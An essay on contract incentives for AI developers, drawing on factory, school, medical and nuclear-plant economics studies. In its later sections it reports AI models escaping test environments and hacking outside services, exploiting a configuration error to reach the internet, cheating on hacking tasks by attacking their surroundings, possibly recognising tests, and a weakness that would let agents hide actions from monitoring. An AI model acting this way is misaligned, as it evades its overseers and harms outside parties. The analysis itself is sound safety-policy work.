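The case for weak capability rewards depends on the prediction that a contractor paid well for work the buyer can measure will do less of the work the buyer can't. Economists have tested this prediction on factory workers, teachers, doctors and power companies. None of the studies below involves an AI developer, so a buyer has to judge which of these industries AI development resembles.

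The prediction is hard to test because it concerns work that the employer doesn't see. If a researcher relies on the employer's quality records, the workers being studied may take care because they know the employer keeps those records. A good test needs someone who can see the quality of the work when the employer can't.

### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, met this requirement by secretly hiring inspectors. They ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 at five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clocks. Managers counted each worker's output but checked at most 5 percent of the products for defects and did not record who had made them. During the experiment, the inspectors examined every unit out of the workers' sight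 and recorded who had made it.

A session usually lasted three days. On the first day everyone worked as normal. On the second, half the workers, chosen at random, got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the others got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The target averaged 24 percent above normal output, and the bonus was about 40 percent of base pay.

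The bonus raised output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent compared with the encouraging letter. The letter alone raised output by about 9 percent, so comparing the bonus only with a normal day would have overstated its effect on output.

Whether a bonus like this is a mistake depends on how much damage a defect does. Suppose that 2 units in every 100 were defective before. With the bonus, a worker who used to make 100 units makes about 116, of which 4 are defective. The factory gains 14 good units and 2 bad ones. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus itself, it comes out ahead unless a defect does more damage than seven good units are worth. A clock with a missing instruction sheet probably doesn't do that much damage, but a hidden flaw in a frontier model might do far more.

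The average combines very different results from different factories. At the three firms that normally paid a fixed hourly wage, output rose by 29.0 percent and the defect rate rose by 97.0 percent. At the other two, which already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), reports the same contrast.

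Hong and colleagues think the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. This doesn't mean they were more careful. Across the experiment, a 1 percent rise in output went with a 1.87 percent rise in the defect rate. At that ratio, a 3.7 percent rise in output would raise the defect rate by about 7 percent, which would be easy to miss in a study of this size. In the theory, piece-rate workers have also given up some quality before anyone offers a further bonus.

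A leading AI developer is more like these piece-rate workers, because its private customers already pay it for capability. Adding a modest public bonus might then do little harm, and removing one might bring back little safety work. The private payments would then be a more urgent problem than the bonus. But the explanation for the factory results holds only if each additional unit of effort is harder than the last by a growing amount. In the base example, that amount is constant, so a bonus displaces the same amount of safety work whatever the contractor earns elsewhere, until none is left.

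The experiment has other limits. Hong and colleagues randomised the bonus but not the base pay, so the two kinds of factory may have differed in other ways. The bonus also lasted about a day, and the workers probably expected no second chance to earn it. A contractor hired for several years has more to lose if the buyer catches it cutting corners, but it also has much longer to learn which parts of its work nobody checks.

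### Where quality held up

Hong and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and reported that most found weaker effects or none. In several cases the employer could see the quality of the work. Hossain and List had run a similar experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. The workers Lazear studied earned a fixed amount for each car windscreen they installed but had to replace faulty ones at their own expense.

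Rewards can distort effort in only a small part of the work. In an experiment at an economics journal, Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees for submitting their reports on time. The reports came in much faster, and the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. An AI buyer might see something similar in a developer that still writes excellent reports to the project's director but keeps less detailed internal records.

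The evidence from schools is fairly encouraging for people who favour strong rewards. Experiments by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer in Kenya and by Muralidharan and Sundararaman in India paid teachers for their students' results. Hong and colleagues report that students improved on the rewarded measures and did no worse on the unrewarded ones. A third experiment, by Fryer and Holden, paid the students instead. Low-achieving students did worse on unrewarded work, but high-achieving students did not. Researchers know how to measure even the unrewarded outcomes in such studies, so the results are weaker evidence about curiosity or creative thinking, which opponents of test-based pay worried about.

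Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal found that bonuses for the quality of medical care had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded kinds of quality. This is weak evidence against the theory, because there is no reason to expect a bonus to displace other work if it doesn't increase the work it pays for. A buyer could see the same pattern if its capability bonus were tiny compared with the developer's private sales.

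More surprisingly, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that workers on piece rates did better work than workers on a flat wage. One possible reason is that workers take a piece rate as a sign that the employer is watching closely. Another is gratitude, since Hossain and Li found that workers who received a generous piece rate improved the quality of their work even though their pay did not depend on quality. Hong and colleagues warn that some such experiments used temporary or irregular workers, so it is hard to know whether the goodwill would last.

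However, the review counts five studies of existing workplaces that give the theory some support, including Lu's comparison of reported and unreported quality in nursing homes. The most plausible explanation for the mixed results is that bonuses damage quality mainly when workers believe nobody will trace a failure back to them. The two experiments in the same factory fit that explanation well, although their tasks also differed.

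### Nuclear plants that had to earn their profits

American nuclear power is a closer comparison than clock packing because its operators have to prevent disasters. About half of the country's reactors moved from weak to strong profit incentives within a few years.

Under the old system, state regulators set electricity prices so that a utility recovered its costs plus a fair return. This was close to cost-plus, although Joskow (*Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, 2014) points out that American regulation gave companies some incentive to control costs for long periods. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred their reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. These companies kept whatever they saved, and some policymakers feared they would cut spending on safety.

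Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, used records from 103 reactors to study how safety changed after *divestiture*, the transfer of a reactor by its utility. Utilities eventually divested 48 of the reactors. She measured how much safety changed at those reactors and subtracted the change at the others over the same years. This removes permanent differences between plants and nationwide trends, which matter because unsafe events were becoming rarer everywhere.

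No record shows the chance of a meltdown directly, so Hausman counted less serious events that operators would find hard to hide. An *initiating event* is an unplanned shutdown or change in power, which shows up on the meters that record the plant's electricity output. *Escalated enforcement* means that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, issued a plant a formal citation, fine or order for a significant violation. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from Hausman's standard errors.

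| Measure | Change after divestiture | 95% range | Change at a given level of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% |
| Escalated enforcement | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% |

The last column adjusts for the roughly 10 percent more electricity that divested reactors produced. A reactor that runs longer has more time in which something can go wrong. If events rise in proportion to output, a 17 percent fall in initiating events is a fall of about 27 percent per unit of electricity, close to the 28 percent that Hausman estimated directly.

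None of the changes in the second column is statistically significant at the 5% level, because the events are rare. The average reactor had less than one initiating event a year and one fire every 14 years. Workers' exposure to radiation also seemed to fall, but that estimate is even less certain. The data are still evidence against a large increase in initiating events or serious violations, but fires could have increased by as much as a quarter.

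*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) concludes that safety improved and that generating the extra electricity did not harm the public. This is nearly the opposite of what critics of divestiture feared.

### Why profit and safety pointed the same way

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for plants that burn fossil fuels. If a fossil-fuel plant sets the market price at its own cost, a nuclear plant earns a margin of 1.88 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor then loses about $450,000 each day it is idle. In a sample Hausman checked, reactors ran below half power for an average of four days after an initiating event and seven days after a fire. At that rate, an event costs the owner roughly $1.8 million and a fire $3.2 million, before any repairs.

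A regulated utility had less reason to worry about such losses. When its reactor stopped, it could generate electricity at a more expensive plant and pass the cost on to its customers. It could pass on maintenance costs too, so it was unclear from theory alone which system would lead to better maintenance. The results suggest the new owners managed their plants better. One of them, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another on the company jet to fix a generator.

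In the two-task model's terms, reliability and safety were complements at these plants, because the same maintenance often served both. Strong rewards have also improved reliability at other kinds of power plant. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites research on Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies. Unplanned outages at those plants fell by 25 percent.

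Federal inspectors strengthened the link between safety and profit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant it considers unsafe, so the owner can lose income even over a violation that would never stop the turbines. In a London School of Economics blog post, Hausman (2014) says that her explanation "relies heavily on a strong safety regulator" and that the result might not hold under looser rules.

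Research on nuclear reactors also suggests that outside scrutiny helps. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors reviewed for longer before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Regulators did not choose at random which reactors to review for longer, so differences the study did not account for may explain part of the pattern. If the effect is real, it favours reviewing an AI system before release, while the developer still needs the buyer's approval.

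The reactors' owners also had reason to watch one another. When Hausman wrote, each had to carry $375 million of private insurance, and an accident at any plant could require every owner to pay about $112 million per reactor into a common fund. With 104 reactors, the fund could reach almost $12 billion, and the federal government was responsible for anything beyond that. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body because operators realised that one disaster could close all their plants. Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI developers, in which they jointly own an insurer.

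### How much weight the nuclear result can bear

The improvement may be smaller than Hausman estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. Hausman had tested her results by dropping one year at a time, which would not show whether they depended on two years together. She answered the criticisms in *Comment* (Hausman, 2019). An improvement that depends so heavily on two years is weak evidence that strong incentives make reactors safer. Still, Lei and Tsai's results don't support the fear that divestiture made reactors more dangerous.

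The reactors that changed hands may also have improved somewhat without new owners. From 1996 to 1998 they produced 70 percent of the electricity they were designed for, compared with 82 percent at the others, mainly because a few plants had long outages. Hausman found that the enforcement record of the transferred reactors was getting worse before the transfer. Some troubled plants recover under any owner, and this could account for part of the fall in enforcement actions. The other safety measures showed little sign of worsening before the transfer.

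A more basic difficulty is that the theory predicts neglect of *unmeasured* work, and Hausman could study only what somebody had measured. She assumes that plants with fewer fires and shutdowns also have a lower risk of disaster. This is reasonable for maintenance that affects both, but she accepts that it may not hold for work that doesn't affect the plant's output, such as storing used fuel and securing the site. A company could get better at avoiding costly shutdowns while guarding its used fuel less carefully, and her main measures might not show it.

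Meltdowns are too rare for the data to show whether divestiture made them more likely. The data cover roughly 400 reactor-years at divested reactors. Even if divestiture had doubled the yearly chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time would have fallen only from 96 to 92 percent.

### Power cuts under price caps

Local electricity networks show what can happen when a company saves money on something its customers notice only later. Price caps give the company that runs the wires a reason to save on everything, including repairs and cutting back trees. *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009) reports that reliability in Ontario declined after ten years of this kind of regulation. This doesn't prove that the regulation caused the decline, since bad weather and ageing equipment can also cause power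 cuts. But the theory predicts such a decline when a company earns more by spending less and has no separate reward for reliability.

Regulators can correct for this fairly easily because they can time a power cut. Suppose better maintenance would spare each customer an hour without power every year. It would cost $8 per customer, and customers would be willing to pay $20 for it. Under a simple price cap, the company would lose $8 per customer by doing the work, so it doesn't do it. If it also has to pay each customer $20 for every hour of lost power, it gains $12 per customer by doing the work. The regulator can then keep giving the company a strong incentive to save money on everything else.

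Correcting this takes a lot of administration. Joskow notes that even apparently simple price caps are complicated to run and depend partly on the auditing and record-keeping that regulators developed for cost-based pricing. Regulators need these especially to account for service quality and to stop companies from gaming the rules. A public buyer should not expect to need fewer auditors under a fixed-price AI contract.

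### Does an AI developer resemble a reactor or a clock factory?

AI safety work probably resembles both the reactor and the factory, depending on the task. For failures that customers soon notice, such as leaked data, the developer has much the same reason to take care as a reactor's owner has to prevent a shutdown, and strong commercial incentives may well help. For hidden flaws, the factory whose managers could not trace defects is a better comparison.

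The buyer could try to make more AI safety work resemble the reactor case by reserving the right to suspend the project until the contractor has explained a serious incident. A hidden safety problem would then cause a delay, which the contractor can't ignore. But the strength of the threat depends on how much income the contractor could lose. A four-day suspension of a contract worth $100 million a year delays or removes about $1.1 million of income. Four days without any sales would cost Anthropic about $740 million at its third-quarter rate. Only a regulator with authority over the developer's whole business could threaten the larger loss, and the reactors' owners faced a regulator of that kind.

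Inspecting AI developers would also be harder. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant with written technical standards, test the equipment and watch staff carry out maintenance. AI developers have few safety standards that are as settled, and their models may recognise when they are being tested. The nuclear evidence therefore gives a public buyer good reason to use strong incentives alongside a capable inspector who can stop the work, but much less reason to use them before such an inspector exists.

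### Signs a buyer can watch for

A buyer needs a record of how the contractor worked before the bonus began, because otherwise it can't tell whether anything has changed. Hong and colleagues had a full day of normal work to compare with. A public buyer could spend the first few months of a contract paying a flat fee and sampling the contractor's ordinary records.

The sample need not be large if the buyer watches something frequent. For example, it could ask how often engineers properly investigate an unexpected training result. Suppose they do so 80 percent of the time before the bonus and 60 percent afterwards. To have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of results to check in each period is

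n = (1.645 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 64

A capable inspector could check 128 results in a few weeks, while judging the contractor by serious accidents would take hundreds of contract-years. The inspector should choose the results at random and without warning, since the factory experiment worked only because the workers didn't know anyone was checking.

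The studies suggest several signs that a bonus is drawing effort away from safety:

- Measured output rises sharply soon after the bonus starts, and randomly sampled work gets worse at the same time. This is what happened in the factories with hourly wages. A rise in output alone may only mean that the bonus is working.
- Work that nobody signs gets shorter or vaguer, as the referees' comments to authors did. In an AI project this might be the notes that engineers leave for one another during training.
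- Tasks that have no effect on delivery slip first. The reactors' version would be the storage of used fuel. For a developer it might be the security of old model weights or the upkeep of logs.
- Staff report that managers punished them for raising concerns, or the buyer learns of a problem that the contractor had kept back. Hausman checked violations of both kinds as possible signs of concealment, and found that they were less common after divestiture. They were too rare for a firm conclusion.
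- Care declines as the contract or the model nears its end. Hausman warns that the owner of a plant close to shutting down might skip repairs because it expects no further profit from them. A developer may lose interest in the same way once its best engineers have moved to the next model.

Some of these changes take years to appear. Hausman found that the differences between the two groups of reactors grew over time, and Ontario's regulators had a decade of experience before the magazine called their experiment a failure. The buyer should therefore keep checking even if the first year shows no distortion.

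A worrying sign may also have an innocent cause. For example, follow-up might decline because a new model produces many more odd results than the last one. The buyer can test whether the bonus is the cause by copying the swap in the factory experiment. It would suspend the bonus for half of the project's teams for three months, keep their fixed pay the same, and then switch the two halves. If each group investigates more carefully when its bonus stops, the bonus is probably the cause, and the buyer should reduce it.

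## Put the terms together: a worked contract

Suppose a public project hires a developer to train and deliver a frontier model over three years. Both sides expect the work to cost $1 billion, mostly for chips and staff. The developer also sells models to private customers. One unit of surplus in the base example again stands for $100 million.

The first term covers measurement, because all the later terms depend on it. The project writes its own capability tests and keeps them private. Before signing, the developer agrees to open its training logs to inspectors. For the first six months no payment depends on any result, so the project gets a record of how the developer normally works. If the developer refused to open its logs, the project could not use inspections and would do better to look for another contractor.

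Next the project has to decide whether to pay for capability. That depends mainly on g, the number that describes whether capability and safety work compete, and the project doesn't know what g is.

### A bonus when nobody knows g

The table shows how total surplus changes when the buyer replaces a flat fee with a capability rate of 0.67.

| Relation between the tasks | Change if safety effort is worth 2 | Change if safety effort is worth 10 |
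|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | −0.41 | −3.96 |
| No interaction (g = 0) | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | +1.37 | +4.93 |

The largest loss works out as follows. Under a flat fee the developer does 2/3 of a unit of each kind of work. The buyer's benefit is 2/3 + 10 × 2/3 = 7.33. The developer's cost is

½(2/3)² + ½(2/3)² + ½(2/3)(2/3) − 2/3 − 2/3 = −0.67

The cost is negative because the developer has its own reasons for doing some of the work. The surplus is therefore 7.33 + 0.67 = 8.00. With the bonus, capability effort rises to 1.56 and safety effort falls to 0.22. The benefit drops to 3.78, the cost is −0.37 and the risk premium is 0.11, so the surplus is 3.78 + 0.37 − 0.11 = 4.04. The bonus therefore reduces the surplus by 3.96, or $396 million.

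The higher value of safety also raises the possible gain from the bonus, from 1.37 to 4.93, so it is not by itself a reason to choose a flat fee. The bonus lowers safety effort by 0.44 units if the tasks compete and raises it by 0.44 units if they help each other, so valuing safety more highly adds the same amount to the loss and the gain. A buyer that thinks the three cases equally likely expects to gain 0.43 from the bonus, whether a unit of safety effort is worth 2, 10 or 1,000.

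The value of safety starts to matter when one case is more likely than another. Suppose the tasks either compete or help each other. If safety is worth 2, the flat fee is better when the chance that they compete is above 77 percent. That threshold drops to 55 percent if safety is worth 10, and it never falls below 50 percent, however much safety is worth.

These calculations treat every unit of safety effort as equally valuable, but the first units probably prevent the most harm. Suppose the model has a 4% chance of causing a serious accident if the developer does no safety work, and each unit of safety effort halves that chance. If the tasks compete, the bonus raises the chance from 2.5% to 3.4%. If they help each other, it lowers the chance from 1.0% to 0.7%. If the two cases are equally likely, the bonus increases the average risk by about 0.3 percentage points, because it does most of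 its damage when the developer is already doing little safety work. If the accident would be bad enough, that increase outweighs everything the bonus achieves, which is the better argument for a flat fee.

A cautious buyer could instead minimise its largest possible regret. It would then choose the bonus, since the 4.93 it could miss under a flat fee is more than the 3.96 it could lose with the bonus. That seems the wrong kind of caution for a project worried about disasters, because the buyer would miss the 4.93 only if the developer already does two units of safety work under a flat fee.

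Higher stakes do make it more valuable to find out what g is. A buyer that gave the three cases equal odds and learned g before setting the rate could leave out the bonus if the tasks compete. Knowing g would be worth about $14 million if safety is worth 2, and $132 million if it is worth 10. The project could therefore afford a first-year trial like the one described earlier, in which only some teams get a bonus. In the base example, safety effort falls by g units for each unit of capability effort that the bonus adds. A developer that wanted to keep the bonus would try to look careful during the trial, so inspectors would have to choose the records without warning.

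### Which safety work competes with capability

Until it has run a trial, the project can look at what developers already do. The clearest cases of competition are delays. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that scores a model's attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI writes that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

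The new safeguards also use chips that could have gone to capability work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. In September the company paused training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

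Anthropic then delayed a model without having had an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei on the decision to put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The two-task model describes this move, since those engineers cannot do both jobs at once.

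Commercial pressure seems to limit how long such delays last. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors who want quick releases.

The companies' accounts may overstate how much they gave up. Both continued smaller-scale work during their delays, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would have moved its chips to later stages of training at that point in its normal cycle anyway. An outsider can't easily tell, and neither could a buyer that paid a developer for each week of delay.

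Restricting a model's release conflicts with selling it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that extra checks on Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, the features that most distinguished it from its predecessor.

Work on reliability and following instructions may well help capability. To test whether its models would cheat, OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra was much better at hacking. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. This makes sense,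 because a model that earns points by cheating is not learning to do the task.

One pair of models is weak evidence, though. A company can improve both safety and capability by spending more on each, even if work on one doesn't make the other easier. Astra might also have recognised the traps. And OpenAI stopped the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

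Security work benefits from capability more directly. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found previously unknown ways out, including a flaw in widely used software, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. More capable agents can do this sort of search with less effort, the kind of interaction that makes g negative. They also need stronger containment, which makes safety work more valuable but doesn't justify a capability bonus.

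Some safety work competes with capability over a month but helps it over three years. For example, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Extending the monitoring in the spring would have taken engineers away from other projects, but it might have prevented a summer of stopped training. If a buyer does pay a capability bonus, it should base the bonus on the final model rather than on quarterly scores, which would discourage this kind of work.

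Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can monitor it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful training and good monitoring can improve the product, but holding the model back almost never does, at least before the next model is due. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hoped that companies would compete on safety but concluded that they had to slow capability work so that risk prevention could keep up. The hope and the conclusion are both reasonable if they concern different safety tasks.

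The project can already test for reliability, and private customers will pay for it. Long investigations and a willingness to wait are harder to get, and they mostly compete with capability. An official might therefore assign a 50% chance that safety work competes with capability work, a 30% chance that it helps, and a 20% chance that the two don't interact. In the base example, the best capability rate would then be 0.57 if a unit of safety effort is worth 2, and zero if it is worth 10.

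### The rest of the draft

This project fears a serious accident and values safety effort at 10, so the draft has no capability bonus. The developer receives a fixed fee of $200 million and must still meet a minimum capability score. The project would add a bonus if the first-year trial showed that teams with a bonus investigated odd results as often as teams without one. It would also prefer a bonus if it learned that the developer did almost no safety work under a flat fee, because the bonus would then have little safety work to displace.

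The developer bears 20 cents of each dollar of cost above $1 billion and keeps 20 cents of each dollar saved below it. This is close to the best share in the earlier example with hidden safety spending. It also makes safeguards like OpenAI's much cheaper for the developer. Monitoring $300 million of the project's computing at a cost of 20 percent would come to $60 million. The developer would pay all of that under a fixed price but only $12 million under these terms. A fixed price would be better if the project could specify the safety work in detail, or if the developer didn't want to do any.

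The draft also has to say what happens when the developer stops work for safety reasons. The project costs about $0.9 million a day on average, so halting everything for six weeks would cost $38 million. The developer's 20 percent share of that would be less than $8 million. An early-delivery bonus of $1 million a day would add another $42 million to the developer's loss, so the draft has no such bonus. The deadline moves back by the length of any safety delay that an outside evaluator confirms. If the evaluator finds that nobody was investigating anything, the buyer stops paying for the idle time.

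An exclusivity clause prevents the developer from selling the project's model, or models derived from it, for two years after delivery. In the base example, where private customers pay 0.5 per unit of capability effort and safety effort is worth 10, the clause adds a net $217 million. If safety effort were worth only 2, the clause would lose $50 million and the project should drop it. The project should also drop the clause if private customers reward the same safety work it wants.

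The project pays the outside evaluator separately and gives it access during training. Some evidence suggests that such evaluators find flaws developers miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and found two new flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with another technique, the testers built an attack that worked about half the time. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A public contract should therefore pay the evaluator to return and verify any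 fixes.

Finally, the developer loses the $200 million fee if inspectors find that it skipped precautions it had agreed to take. Suppose those precautions cost $50 million and inspectors have a 25% chance of noticing that they are missing. The expected loss from skipping them is also $50 million, so the fee is just large enough to deter skipping them if there is also any chance of a visible accident. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of noticing, the project would need either better inspectors or a fee of about $500 million. The developer doesn't risk the fee by reporting problems itself.

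The draft contract doesn't pay for safety scores at first. Once the project has a year of ordinary results to compare with, the contract could add a small payment for scores on safety tests that the developer has not seen. It should stop that payment if the untested work gets worse.

### Four packages compared

A government might choose a simpler contract, so the table compares four packages for a developer whose private customers pay 0.5 for each unit of capability effort, when safety and capability compete. Every package with a capability bonus sets it at 0.67. The effort figures leave out the effect of cost sharing. Including it would make the fixed-price contract look worse.

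| Package | Developer's safety effort | Likely failure | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability bonus, fixed price | 0 | Developer drops slow investigations to save money and raise scores | Scores rise quickly while randomly chosen logs show fewer follow-ups |
| Flat fee, reimbursed cost | 0.33 | Developer wastes money and sends its best people to commercial work | Bills rise, chips sit idle and senior staff leave the project |
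| Flat fee, reimbursed cost, exclusivity and a separate evaluator | 0.67, plus the evaluator's work | Developer leaves safety to the evaluator, and its methods reach the parent company | Evaluator finds problems that engineers had seen but not reported, and the parent's products soon use similar methods |
| Capability bonus payable only after inspection | 0, beyond what inspectors check | Developer prepares for the inspection, or officials press inspectors to pass a high-scoring model | Nearly every inspection ends in a pass, and later incidents involve work the inspectors never saw |

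The capability bonus with a fixed price is the easiest contract to run and probably the easiest to defend in public, because the project can point to its scores and its budget. It makes sense for buying a model whose failures are easy to see and do little harm. Although it would produce the most impressive figures in the first year, it is the worst of the four contracts for this project.

A flat fee plus reimbursed costs avoids adding to the reward for capability, but it does nothing to offset the reward from private customers. Its failure is also the most obvious, because auditors will find some waste and newspapers will report it. Officials may then switch to a fixed price. Before they do, they should check whether the developer has also been doing safety work that a fixed price would end.

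The inspected bonus pays for capability only if the developer also passes on safety, but the inspection is a weak deterrent when scores are low. Suppose the bonus is $10 million per point and inspectors again have a 25% chance of noticing skipped precautions. A developer that has gained five points risks an expected loss of only $12.5 million, so it will skip the precautions and save the $50 million. One that has gained 30 points risks $75 million and will take the precautions, but by then it has a model that the government badly wants, and inspectors will be under pressure to approve it. Putting the fixed fee at risk avoids this problem because the amount doesn't depend on the score.

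It also matters who decides whether the developer has passed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the model's development when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities on 7 August. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. That conclusion may have been right, but the company set the standard, ran most of the tests and judged the result itself. In a public contract, the project's own managers should not make this decision either, because they also want the model.

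The inspectors could ask the developer for a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case gives inspectors specific claims to check against the training logs. For example, if the developer claims that it investigated every sign of deception, the inspectors can pick ten odd results and ask what happened to each.

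The draft contract therefore includes exclusivity, a separate evaluator and a fixed fee that depends on inspection. If the developer refused exclusivity, the project could accept a limit on private use of the project's staff and chips instead. If the developer refused that too, the project would have only the flat fee, reimbursed costs and inspections, and in the base example it should expect about half as much unpaid safety work. It could spend the money it would have paid for exclusivity on having more of its own people present during training.
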